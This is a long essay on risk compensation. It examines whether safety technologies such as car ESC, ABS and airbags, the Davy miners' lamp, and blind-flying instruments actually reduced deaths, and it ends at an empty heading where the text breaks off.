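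The figures only cover crashes up to 2004, when ESC was fairly new, and its long-term effect could be smaller. But the gains were large enough for NHTSA to require ESC in all new cars and light trucks from September 2011. Every ESC system until then had included ABS, so the rule in effect made ABS standard too, fifteen years after the agency had shelved a requirement for it.

Part of the difference is mechanical. ABS works only when the driver brakes hard, and it cannot correct a car that is sliding because the driver turned too sharply. Kahane and Dang suggest this may explain some of the extra crashes off the road, especially when a car hits a tree or pole sideways. ESC corrects the slide even if the driver does nothing, so drivers don't have to learn a new way to use the brake pedal.

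Driver behaviour is probably another reason. Drivers notice stronger disc brakes at every corner, but a careful driver may go years without feeling ESC activate, and it is hard for drivers to use up a safety margin they never notice. This is a guess, because the crash figures do not show whether drivers with ESC go faster.

### Peltzman and the American safety rules

The best-known claim that drivers cancel out safety improvements predates most of this evidence. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars, which Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists as seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out to measure how many lives these features had saved.

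Peltzman needed to know what the death rate would have been without the rules. His research assistant estimated it statistically from trends in road deaths and in economic and other conditions, and they compared the estimate with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that the assistant could not find any benefit. His 1975 paper concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

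Peltzman's explanation was that people drive less carefully when they are less likely to die in a crash. If so, deaths should fall among car occupants, who gain from the padding and belts, and rise among pedestrians and cyclists, who face the riskier driving without any protection. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside the car offset the benefit to its occupants. If that is right, the rules moved harm from people who chose the risk to people who did not, even though total deaths stayed the same. Peltzman (1975) was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, where he called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

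The weak point is the estimate of what the 1972 death rate would have been without the rules, which nobody can observe. If something else pushed deaths up in those years, such as more young drivers, the method would count the effect as riskier driving. Critics soon took up the argument, and *Accident Analysis & Prevention* printed an exchange between Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*.

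Most later analyses suggested that riskier driving did not fully offset the benefits of the safety standards. A 1981 analysis that allowed for the type and age of vehicles linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths between 1975 and 1978. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's explanation predicts. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but much larger safety gains from engineering.

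The most damaging of these results is that Peltzman's model gave the opposite answer with richer data, which suggests that his finding depended on the data he happened to have. The idea behind it has held up better, since most later tests have found some offsetting. But few economists would now expect the offsetting to cancel the whole benefit of a seat belt.

### Airbags and the problem of who buys them

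Studies of national death rates also cannot show who drives the safer cars. If careful people buy those cars first, their careful driving makes the equipment look more effective than it is. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to solve this by following individual drivers.

The researchers surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records from 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with ABS. To separate the effect of the equipment from the kind of person who buys it, the researchers used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned such a car before. Both should influence the purchase but not otherwise affect the chance of a crash. Past ownership is a doubtful choice, because someone who has always bought safe cars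 may also have always driven carefully.

They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices, and that neither had a statistically significant effect on crashes or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

Their data do not really support such a firm conclusion. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags cut such injuries by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 70% fall to a 30% rise. The paper gives two engineering estimates of the reduction in injuries, one of 20% and one of up to 40%. If the paper's own 20% estimate is right, drivers kept the whole benefit by the lower engineering estimate and half of it by the higher one. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out partial or complete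 offsetting, but they cannot rule out zero offsetting either.

They also did not measure how fast anyone drove. They point out that average speeds rose in those years while the death rate stayed roughly flat, but Congress repealed the national 55 mph speed limit in 1995, which would have raised speeds with or without airbags. Their case is stronger where they cite direct observation, such as Smiley's report that taxi drivers with ABS followed other cars more closely.

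Winston and colleagues add that a faster trip is itself a benefit, which is true for the driver but leaves out the harm to pedestrians.

### Cars that brake and steer for the driver

Newer systems take over parts of driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps to a speed the driver has chosen and slows down when the car ahead is too close. Partial automation also steers, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent. In 2006 Winston and colleagues predicted that drivers would respond to collision-avoidance systems by following more closely at higher speeds or paying less attention.

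The prediction about attention looks right, because drivers in the four-week trials of partial automation grew less attentive over time. They did not necessarily crash more, since the car may compensate for a short lapse, but their inattention made them dependent on a system that can miss something.

The evidence on crashes seems more favourable. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite their 2025 study with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. Both economists had earlier argued that drivers cancelled the benefits of airbags and ABS. National figures do not yet show a gain. The long fall in the US road death rate stopped around 2010, though many things besides driver assistance affect it.

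The effect on speed is harder to judge, because a driver with adaptive cruise control still chooses how fast to go and might go faster because the car will keep its distance. Automatic emergency braking is more like ESC, since it acts without the driver and most people will rarely feel it work. I expect its benefit to last longer than that of partial automation, which drivers notice on every trip.

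ESC's record points the same way, although the comparison is only suggestive until someone measures the speeds of drivers with and without these systems.

Maheshri and Winston doubt most of the methods that could settle such questions. Drivers on a test track don't risk injury or a repair bill, so they have less reason to be careful. Police records cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they miss the crashes a device prevented. Volunteers with cameras in their cars may be more careful than other drivers, and may drive better because they are being watched. Long trials of partial automation also rely on such volunteers, so if this objection is right, ordinary owners may be even less attentive than the people in those trials. Maheshri and Winston expect the problem to ease with fully autonomous cars, because the driver becomes a passenger whose willingness to take risks no longer affects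 how the car moves.

They also warn the US government against requiring automated features too early on the strength of inflated estimates. ABS supports this warning, since a rule based on the track tests would have been expected to save lives that it didn't save. But waiting can do harm too. ESC was on sale for fourteen years before it became compulsory in every new American car, and if the early estimates are even roughly right, many people died in that time in cars that it would have kept on the road.

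## The miners' safety lamp and gassier coal seams

The safety lamp that the chemist Humphry Davy designed for coal miners in 1815 let them work in places that mine owners had abandoned or never opened, whereas better brakes mostly changed how people drove on roads they already used. Recorded deaths rose after the lamp arrived, and people have disagreed ever since about how much the lamp was to blame.

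### Firedamp and wire gauze

Coal seams give off firedamp, a gas that is mostly methane. It has no colour or smell, and it gathers under the roof because it is lighter than air. The most explosive mixture is about one part gas to eight parts air, according to Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*. An explosion leaves "afterdamp", a mixture of gases that suffocates people who survived the blast. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) reports that John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in north-east England, estimated in 1813 that fire caused only a quarter of the deaths and afterdamp the rest.

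Most miners worked by candlelight. Where the gas was bad, they used a steel mill, a toothed wheel that someone spun against a flint to throw off sparks. It gave little light, and in some mixtures it could set off the gas. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys, and local people founded a society to look for a remedy. The society approached Davy, who began intensive work in October 1815 and had a lamp ready to try underground by January 1816. George Stephenson, then the engineer at Killingworth colliery and later famous for his locomotives, built his own lamp in the same months. In *Safety Underground* (2015), James calls the two inventions almost certainly independent.

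Davy put an oil flame inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Flame spreads through a gas because each burning layer heats the next until it ignites. Firedamp can pass through the gauze and burn inside the cylinder, but the wire absorbs heat from the burning gas at the holes, spreads it over the whole cylinder and releases it to the air. The gas outside therefore stays too cool to ignite.

The lamp also worked as a gas detector. When there was firedamp in the air, the flame grew taller and turned blue at the edges, and in a richer mixture fire filled the whole cylinder. If there was too little oxygen, the lamp went out. Miners had similarly judged the air by the sparks of a steel mill, which grew brighter as the air neared the explosive point and turned blood-red when there was more gas. But a miner with a Davy lamp could see the warning and carry on working.

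Shropshire Caving and Mining Club's *Old News items* reprints an account of an accident at Wallsend colliery, on the Tyne, in 1818. Two men and two boys were working in an explosive mixture when one of the men put out his lamp while trimming it. A boy took it away to relight it, hurried back and fell, and the corner of an iron rail plate tore a hole in the lamp's gauze. The explosion killed all four. They had depended entirely on the gauze, because a naked flame would have set off an explosion at any moment of the shift.

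### Coal that candles could not reach

In the gassiest pits, miners using the old methods could take no more than a third of the coal, according to Smiles's *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson*. Owners had abandoned some pits altogether. The lamp let them reopen these pits, and also mine the thick pillars of coal that miners had left to hold up the roof.

In 1829, Buddle told a House of Lords committee that many working collieries, including old ones that had reopened and were producing the best coal, would have been idle without the lamp (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). He had compared deaths over 34 years, with the lamp in use for a little under half that time, and found the loss of life "nearly about the same" before and after its introduction. He thought the lamp had made explosions less likely in any given mine but had also led owners to work more dangerous ones.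 Fifty years later, Boyd reported him as saying that deaths had increased, which goes further than his testimony.

Buddle was not neutral, since he managed collieries and had publicly defended the lamp after ten months' use, in a statement that Davy printed in *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*. But he volunteered that the lamp had not reduced deaths, which he would hardly have done if he had only wanted to praise it.

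The owners had strong reasons to reopen gassy pits. Buddle put the cost of sinking a single pit, including its machinery, at more than £30,000 in several cases. A Davy lamp cost five or six shillings, so the same money would buy at least 100,000 lamps.

### The Bensham seam at Wallsend

The Bensham seam at Wallsend was among the seams the lamp made workable. Buddle called it dangerous and said miners could work it only with Davy lamps. After an explosion at the colliery killed 52 people in 1821, the owners improved the ventilation, and according to the Northern Mine Research Society's *Wallsend Colliery Explosion*, the colliery had no accidents for the next fourteen years.

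On the morning of 18 June 1835 an under-manager inspected the pit and judged it safe. It exploded at about two that afternoon, killing 102 people by the usual count. The contemporary report in Co-Curate's *Wallsend Colliery Disaster 1835* gives 101 deaths among the 105 people underground, and 75 of the dead were boys. The men who cut the coal had finished for the day, leaving mostly boys and young men to haul it to the shaft.

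At the inquest the coroner mentioned the explosion of 1821, but told the jury that it was not their place to say whether the owners should have kept working the seam. The decision therefore stayed with the owners, and the risk fell mainly on children.

Newcastle University's *The Wallsend Explosion* quotes an 1835 account of gas seeping through the crevices of a door and catching fire at a man's candle. If the explosion began that way, a candle elsewhere in the pit set it off, and the Davy lamps that had made it possible to work the seam did not fail.

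### What the 1835 committee counted

The House of Commons had appointed a committee on mining accidents two weeks earlier. The committee found 447 recorded deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp came into use and 538 in the eighteen years after, a rise of 20%.

In Boyd's summary, the committee attributed the rise to greater coal production, the larger underground workings that resulted, and owners opening new and "more fiery" seams, though some modern accounts say it blamed the lamp. The committee praised the lamp and said that owners should compel miners to use it in some pits that still relied on ordinary lights. But it also wrote that "ignorance and a false reliance upon its merits" had led to disasters.

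Both accounts are therefore partly right. The committee did not think the lamp was worse than a candle, but two of its explanations depend partly on the lamp. Owners could open the gassiest seams only because they had it, and some of the extra coal came from those seams.

Mining more coal also meant more exposure to risk, so the totals alone cannot show whether mining became more dangerous. Boyd puts British output at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816. *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* (Murray and Silvestre, 2015) puts it at about 50 million in 1850. If output grew steadily between those dates, the comparison looks roughly like this.

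| | 18 years before the lamp | 18 years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 447 | 538 | 20% more |
| Coal mined (million tons) | about 215 | about 375 | about 75% more |
| Recorded deaths per million tons | about 2.1 | about 1.4 | about 30% fewer |

The early output figures are little better than guesses. If they are a third too low, the fall in deaths per ton shrinks to about a fifth.

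The death figures are less reliable. The committee said it had failed to get accurate numbers because many counties sent none. Murray and Silvestre's figures for 1854, which cover every kind of accident, work out to about 15 deaths per million tons, ten times the committee's rate. The committee must have missed most deaths, especially those of men killed one at a time.

The committee probably missed a larger share of deaths in the earlier period. Before about 1814, coroners did not usually hold inquests on miners killed at work. They held them much more often after the society founded in response to Felling complained to magistrates. Some of the rise in recorded deaths from 447 to 538 may therefore be due to better record-keeping, in which case deaths per ton fell by more than the table shows.

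The table could also be wrong in the other direction, because most of the recorded deaths were probably in the north-east and it divides them by the output of the whole country. If north-eastern output grew more slowly than the national total, deaths per ton fell less there than the table shows. They would still have fallen, though, unless north-eastern output grew by less than 20% over the period.

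James avoids this problem by using deaths and output for the north-eastern coalfield alone. He reports that deaths per million tons rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined slowly, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95 people. Oddly, he does not report 1835 as another exception, although an explosion at Wallsend that year killed more people and mines were probably producing less coal then. He may have averaged the figures over several years. Still, the turning point fits the arrival of the lamp well.

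The risk to each miner is harder to estimate. Buddle counted about 12,000 colliery workers on the Tyne in 1829 and thought there were another 9,000 on the Wear. If this workforce had grown by more than a fifth since before the lamp, which seems likely given how much coal output had risen, the recorded risk per worker fell as well.

The accident rate seems to have fallen while exposure grew enough to push total deaths up. If Buddle was right, the old seams became safer and the extra deaths happened in mines that would otherwise have stayed shut. Separate figures for old and new seams would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have kept them.

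### Why explosions continued

The lamp might have saved more lives if it had worked as well in mines as in the laboratory. The gauze is reliable only while the wire stays cool and the air is nearly still, as The Spectator explained in its 1843 review, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*. A strong current can drive the flame through the holes. In 1813 Buddle was sending air through his mines at about 3 feet a second, so a miner walking into that current at 4 feet a second exposed his lamp to a wind of 7 feet a second. Davy knew of this weakness and suggested a shield or a second layer of gauze, but most lamps had neither.

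Dr Pereira, who tested lamps for the 1835 committee, called Davy's "decidedly unsafe" in a current of explosive gas. Stephenson's lamp also had failings in the tests, but it tended to go out when gas became dangerous. At Oaks Colliery in Barnsley in 1857, gas burst from the floor while men were using both types. Every Stephenson lamp within 500 yards went out, while the Davy lamps filled with fire and became hot enough to burn people's hands. This account comes from Smiles, Stephenson's biographer and admirer, but the difference between the lamps seems real.

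The 1835 committee found only one lamp, designed by Upton and Roberts, in which gas did not explode. Five years later no mine in the north had adopted it. The South Shields Committee, a group of local men who spent three years investigating accidents after an explosion there in 1839, found that the lamp went out when carried at walking pace and that its glass clouded over. They expected it to cut output seriously, and feared that irritated miners would take worse risks to keep it alight. The Davy lamp opened up so much coal because men could work by it, even though it was less safe.

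Even so, the safety lamp gave poor light. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* describes a report by journalists who went underground and concluded that bad light was indirectly killing many miners. That is plausible, since a man who cannot see the roof clearly may miss a crack in it. Buddle had already noted in 1813 that everyday accidents killed more miners than explosions did, so dimmer light could have caused many deaths. The 1835 figures left out most deaths from everyday accidents, so they could not show this effect.

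Many miners preferred candles to safety lamps. Five months after Wallsend, a deputy-overman's candle ignited gas that had built up at Burdon Main colliery in Durham, killing eleven people, eight of them boys, according to Northern Mine Research Society's *Burdon Main Colliery Explosion*. When the scientist Michael Faraday visited Haswell after the 1844 disaster, he discovered he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while someone was using a naked candle. These cases provide little evidence about whether the lamp made people reckless, because the people involved were not using it.

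The South Shields Committee's main complaint was that people had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and comparatively neglected the "far more important and safe" method of clearing the gas with fresh air. At one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet across ventilated at least 70 miles of passages. Another colliery depended on children to open and shut the doors that steered the air. In 1826 an eight-year-old at Jarrow left one open, and the explosion killed 34 people.

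This would be risk compensation by the owners, who saved money on shafts because they had lamps, while the miners bore the danger. The evidence is mixed. In 1813 Buddle thought a mine could make use of no more than about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute, but by 1829 he wanted 18,000 in one of his collieries, so ventilation was improving in at least some mines after the lamp arrived. The committee's point still holds if the mines had grown faster than their air supply, as its measurements suggest. The committee also accused Buddle of misleading the 1835 inquiry by greatly exaggerating the cost of extra shafts. If he did, he helped owners avoid the most effective remedy.

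### Better lamps, better air and lower risk

Murray and Silvestre compared official death rates in five countries and found that after 1850 the risk of a fatal mining accident fell by 50 to 75% nearly everywhere. These are their first and last figures for each country, including workers above ground:

| | Period | Deaths per 10,000 workers, first year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1854–1903 | 41.7 | 12.0 | −71% |
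| France | 1853–1901 | 38.7 | 10.2 | −74% |
| Austria | 1875–1903 | 35.1 | 7.7 | −78% |
| Belgium | 1851–1902 | 21.8 | 10.7 | −51% |
| Prussia | 1852–1903 | 16.4 | 19.2 | +17% |

Mines were getting deeper at the same time, and deeper coal generally holds more gas. Near Mons, in Belgium, the average depth rose from 361 to 437 metres in the ten years to 1866. In Britain, total deaths did not fall even though the risk to each miner did. Output per worker was almost the same in 1903 as in 1854, but total output had roughly quadrupled, so the number of miners had grown about as much. The death rates imply about 900 deaths in 1854 and 1,000 in 1903.

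Part of the improvement came from lamps that worked in moving air. With the early lamps, two safety measures had conflicted, because more ventilation reduced the gas in a mine but also made the lamps go out or let their flames escape. A miner whose lamp went out might have to walk up to three miles to relight it, or risk relighting it on the spot. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a lamp that gave more light and could stand a breeze, and Belgium made it compulsory in 1851. British mines changed more slowly, and in 1868 about 60% of their safety lamps were still Davy lamps.

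Fans replaced furnaces, which had been the usual way to ventilate a mine. A furnace burned at the bottom of a shaft, and the rising hot air drew more air through the mine. The change took decades, partly because furnaces were cheap. In *New process technologies in European coal production, 1850-1900* (2015), Murray and Silvestre cite a manager who estimated as late as 1901 that a furnace cost a tenth as much to install as a fan.

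Murray and Silvestre compared yearly figures for France and Prussia to test whether fans saved lives. More fans were associated with fewer deaths from explosions but had no clear link with deaths from roof falls, as one would expect if fans, rather than general improvements in safety, were responsible. The sample has only 54 yearly observations, and they had no comparable figures for lamps, so they could not measure how much lamps contributed.

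They doubt that regulation did much. Britain's death rate had fallen by more than half before the law of 1872 set up something like modern inspection, and it rose for the next few years. But technology and law are hard to separate when a government orders mines to use a better lamp, as Belgium's did. Belgian inspection may also have worked earlier. Lord Wharncliffe told the House of Lords in 1849 that Belgian mines under government inspection had raised 20% more coal with 20% fewer fatal accidents (Hansard).

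Prussia is the exception, and it suggests that rapid growth can make mining more dangerous. Its death rate rose by two-thirds between mid-century and 1870 and began to fall only in the 1880s. Murray and Silvestre found that the risk to each worker tended to rise with output, perhaps because mines hired less experienced temporary workers in busy years. If so, a device that lets miners reach more coal can raise the accident rate as well as exposure, even if the device never fails.

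## Flying by instruments at night and in cloud

Cloud, fog and darkness limited early pilots much as gas limited coal owners. The instruments that let pilots fly in these conditions were brought together in the late 1920s, but pilots still needed training to use them safely. In 1934 the US Army hurriedly fitted some to its aircraft, gave its pilots little practice with them, and sent the pilots out to carry the mail in a bad winter.

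### Why a pilot without a horizon loses control

The inner ear senses rotation with three loops of fluid called the semicircular canals. When the head begins to turn, the fluid lags behind, and the brain interprets the lag as turning. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, usually within about 20 seconds, and the feeling fades. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

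*Aviation in the U.S. Army, 1919-1939* (Maurer, 1987) describes how David Myers, an army doctor in California, showed pilots he thought overconfident that they couldn't trust their sense of motion when they couldn't see. He spun them in a revolving chair with their eyes closed, gently stopped it and asked which way they were turning. They always named the wrong direction, and opened their eyes to find the chair standing still.

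The sense of weight is no more help. In a properly flown turn the pilot feels pressed straight down into the seat, as in level flight. A plane at speed v, banked at an angle φ, turns at a rate of

ω = g tan φ / v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the pilot feels 1/cos φ times as heavy as usual. At 100 knots (51 m/s), a 15° bank takes the plane round a full circle in about two minutes and makes the pilot feel 3.5% heavier, which hardly anyone would notice.

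Planes of the 1920s tended to drift into such turns by themselves, like a car with nobody holding the wheel, as American Heritage puts it. In a bank, part of the wings' lift pulls the plane sideways and less holds it up, so the nose drops and the speed rises. A pilot who believes the wings are level pulls back on the controls to slow down. In a bank this tightens the turn, the nose drops further, and the plane enters what pilots call a graveyard spiral. To recover, the pilot has to level the wings first, but a pilot who can't feel the bank doesn't know the wings need leveling.

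### Twenty pilots and a pair of blue goggles

In *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954) measured how quickly this happens. They worked at the University of Illinois with money from the foundation of the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Their twenty volunteers were aged 19 to 60 and had never flown on instruments, even in practice. The plane was a Beechcraft Bonanza, which none of the volunteers had flown alone. The researchers chose it because it was the hardest light plane to control by their method.

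The researchers covered the artificial horizon, the directional gyro and the rate-of-climb indicator, leaving the turn indicator and the basic instruments. Amber plastic over the windows and blue goggles on the volunteer blocked the view outside. The volunteer then had to fly the plane, and the instructor stopped the clock when it stalled, banked more than 45°, went faster than its normal fast cruising speed, or clearly lost height or direction for some time.

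All twenty lost control. Nineteen went into a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up so steeply that the plane was about to stall. They lasted 178 seconds on average, with a range of 20 seconds to 8 minutes, but seven lasted no more than 65 seconds.

Safety campaigns have since overstated the result by presenting the average as the time a pilot has left to live. The clock stopped when danger began, the plane was hard to fly and loaded as far back as the rules allowed, and the volunteers had no artificial horizon. Bryan and colleagues concluded that such pilots would not survive their first real flight in cloud "except by mere chance", a warning that AOPA's *Which Way Is Up?* still repeats. I mostly agree with it, since all twenty volunteers failed.

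They then taught the same people how to get out of cloud. The pilot takes both hands off the controls, lowers the wheels, reduces power and sets the plane to fly slowly by itself, then uses only the rudder to make a gentle half turn back towards clear air. After an average of two hours' practice under the goggles, the volunteers succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. In the one failure, the pilot forgot to reset the power and sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor spoke up. The test came straight after the lessons, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

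Many pilots who heard about the course objected that it might encourage people to fly on through cloud instead of turning back, which is the risk compensation argument. In response, Bryan and colleagues added a final exercise in which the pupil had to find a named place on instruments and would find that he couldn't. The twenty volunteers' results don't include this exercise, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made anyone more careful.

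### What each instrument replaces

| Instrument | What it shows | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Turn indicator | which way the plane is turning, and how fast | the feeling of turning, which fades |
| Artificial horizon | whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down | the real horizon |
| Directional gyro | the heading, steadily, even during a turn | a landmark ahead |
| Sensitive altimeter | small changes in height | the look of the ground coming up |
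| Radio beam and markers | whether the plane is on the line to the runway, and how far along it | roads, railways and the runway itself |

The turn indicator, artificial horizon and directional gyro all contain a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that resists changes in the direction of its axis and so gives the pilot a reference that does not tilt with the plane. William Ocker, an army pilot, had carried a turn indicator in his flight bag for years. In 1926 Myers gave him the revolving-chair test, which Ocker failed like everyone else. He came back with a turn indicator inside a box that hid the room from him, and correctly named the direction he was turning every time.

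But a turn indicator doesn't show bank directly, and the Illinois volunteers spiralled even though they had one. The artificial horizon is much easier to read because it shows a small picture of what the pilot would see outside. The directional gyro is steadier than a magnetic compass, which swings and gives false readings during turns, but it drifts, so the pilot has to reset it against the compass now and then. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that pilots now call the artificial horizon the attitude indicator and the directional gyro the heading indicator.

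An altimeter measures air pressure, which near the ground falls by about one part in a thousand for every 27 feet (8 m) of height. A sensitive one can show a change of a few feet, but if the pilot has set it for yesterday's pressure, it may be wrong by a few hundred feet. That error is harmless at 5,000 feet but can be fatal on the way down to a runway, so someone on the ground has to radio the current pressure to the pilot.

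### Doolittle's flight

In 1926 the industrialist Daniel Guggenheim set up a fund to promote aviation, and in 1928 it opened the Full Flight Laboratory at Mitchel Field, on Long Island, to work on landing in fog. The Army lent it a pilot, Lieutenant James Doolittle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind*, he ran the laboratory with William Brown, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they studied earlier British and French attempts, including the use of lines of tethered balloons to mark the approach.

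Their own solution combined several new devices. IEEE's *First Blind Flight* lists the Army, the Department of Commerce and the Sperry and Kollsman instrument companies among the contributors. The government laboratory now called NIST supplied a radio beam that showed the direction of the runway and a marker beacon that showed when the plane reached a certain point on the approach.

On 24 September 1929 Doolittle sat in the rear cockpit of a two-seat biplane under a hood that shut out all light. Another pilot, Benjamin Kelsey, rode in front in case something went wrong. Doolittle took off along the beam, climbed to 1,000 feet and made two half turns to the left, which brought him back in line with the field. He came down to 200 feet and held that height until the marker signalled that he had crossed the edge of the field. Then he throttled back to about 60 miles an hour and glided to a landing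 he remembered as "sloppy". The course was 15 miles (24 km) long, according to Transportation History's *An Aviation Legend Makes His Most Pivotal Contribution to Flight Technology* (2020).

The flight showed that the method could work for an outstanding pilot who had practised it many times, at a field with its own beacon. The fund closed the laboratory within months, leaving airlines and the Army to make the method practical. An army pilot, Albert Hegenberger, landed blind with nobody else on board in May 1932, but most army planes still flew without the instruments.

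### The Army carries the mail

The US Post Office had already found that flying mail without instruments was deadly. Of its first 40 pilots, three died in crashes in 1919 and nine more in 1920, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008). For several years it flew the mail only by day and transferred it to trains at dusk. Cockpit instruments, ground beacons and lighted emergency fields then made night flying routine. By 1934 private airlines carried the mail, mostly at night, in planes with good instruments and radios.

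On 9 February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' airmail contracts, which his officials believed were fraudulent, and ordered the Army to start flying the mail in ten days. Benjamin Foulois, who commanded the Army's air arm, had told the Post Office that day that his men could be ready in a week or ten days. Of the roughly 260 pilots who flew the mail, only 31 had more than 50 hours of night flying, and only two had more than 50 hours of instrument flying.

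The Army owned enough directional gyros and artificial horizons but had put few of them into planes, because it was saving them for new bombers. In the rush, mechanics mounted them on boards below the main panel, where pilots could not read them accurately and vibration soon ruined them. The Army's radios could reach the ground from about 15 miles away, compared with 100 miles for the airlines' radios. When one officer asked for thermometers so that pilots would know when ice might form on the wings, the supply division said they would take two months.

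Maurer traces at least one death to how the instruments were fitted. Otto Wienecke, a pilot with more than 1,000 hours of flying, was going from Newark to Cleveland in heavy snow with the artificial horizon mounted in front of his knees. Seen from above, it gave a false reading. He apparently thought he was level and flew into the ground. A pilot with no artificial horizon would probably not have been flying in that snow, or would have crashed sooner.

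Three men died in practice flights before the service began, and by 10 March the death toll was ten. Roosevelt reprimanded Foulois, who stopped the flights for just over a week. Workmen moved the instruments onto shockproof panels, and commanders gave the night flights to more experienced pilots. They also cut the schedule from 40,800 miles a day to 26,100, and night flying from 23,000 miles to 4,800. Pilots in the eastern zone had been allowed to set off if they expected the cloud base to stay above 500 feet, but now it had to be at least 3,000 feet.

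The Army responded to the crashes by improving its equipment and raising its operating limit to suit the pilots it had. Two more men died before the airlines took back the last route on 1 June. The weather had also improved, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

*The Air Mail Fiasco* reports 66 crashes and 12 deaths in 13,000 hours of flying, or about one crash every 200 hours. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *June 1, 1934* also reports 12 deaths but only 57 crashes. Military flying was dangerous even without the mail. The Army lost 54 people in flying accidents in 1934, compared with 46 the year before and 47 the year after, so flying the mail added perhaps eight deaths to the usual yearly number.

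Two airliner crashes in the same few weeks killed 12 people, as many as died in the whole army operation. The airlines therefore compare less favorably with the Army than its critics supposed. But the airliners carried passengers, so one crash could kill eight, and a fair comparison would need the number of hours the airlines flew that winter. The number of army crashes is better evidence than the number of deaths that something was wrong.

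Risk compensation doesn't explain those crashes very well. Many army pilots trusted the new gauges so little that in bad weather they flew low, under the cloud, to keep the ground in sight. They flew in that weather because they had orders to move the mail and newspapers were mocking them when they failed. The Army had taken on the airlines' work, at night and in winter, without the equipment and practice that had made it tolerable.

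Afterwards it bought them, and from 1934 its new planes came with two-way radios. From April 1935, pilots in combat units had to fly 20 to 30 hours a year on instruments, up from 5 to 10. A committee of inquiry led by Newton Baker, a former Secretary of War, also called for more training at night and in bad weather.

### Landing in thicker fog

Flying through cloud is easier than descending out of it to land. Doolittle's beam guided him only left and right, so he had to judge his descent by height and time. The instrument landing system, which American airlines began trying on passenger flights in 1938, adds a second beam that slopes up from the runway at about 3°. The pilot follows both beams down to a fixed height and climbs away if the runway is still not in sight.

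International rules sort these landings by how low the plane may go before the pilot must see something, and by the visibility along the runway. The usual limits are:

| Landing category | Lowest height without seeing the runway or its lights | Lowest visibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet (60 m) | 550 m |
| II | 100 feet (30 m) | 300 m |
| IIIA | under 100 feet, or no set height | 175 m |
| IIIB | under 50 feet, or no set height | 50 m |

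An airliner approaches at around 140 knots (72 m/s) and, on a 3° slope, descends about 12 feet every second. A pilot who first sees the runway from 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown to check that the plane is lined up and correct it if it isn't. From 100 feet, the pilot has about 8 seconds. When visibility is 175 m, the plane covers the whole visible distance in less than two and a half seconds, while a car driver needs 1.5 seconds just to reach the brake. Pilots can't reliably land an airliner by eye in such conditions, so the autopilot lands the plane in the thickest fog.

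British engineers led the work on automatic landing because fog often closed London's airports. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. The British authorities had already decided that automatic landing must cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, which they judged about ten times safer than manual landing. To meet this standard, the Trident had three autopilot channels. If one channel's output differed from the others, the other two overrode it and continued the landing. With a single autopilot that switched off at 50 feet, the crew would have had to take over blind about four seconds before touchdown.

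An airline can't move to a lower limit in the table just by buying the equipment. The regulator has to approve the type of aircraft, the airline's maintenance, and the crew, who must train for these landings and keep in practice. The runway needs special lighting, backup power and radio beams that other aircraft aren't blocking, so controllers space arrivals further apart in fog. If any of these is missing on the day, the higher limit applies again. Regulators later used the same approach to allow closer spacing between aircraft and long ocean flights on two engines: they set the acceptable risk first, then made operators prove they met it.

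### More passengers and fewer deaths

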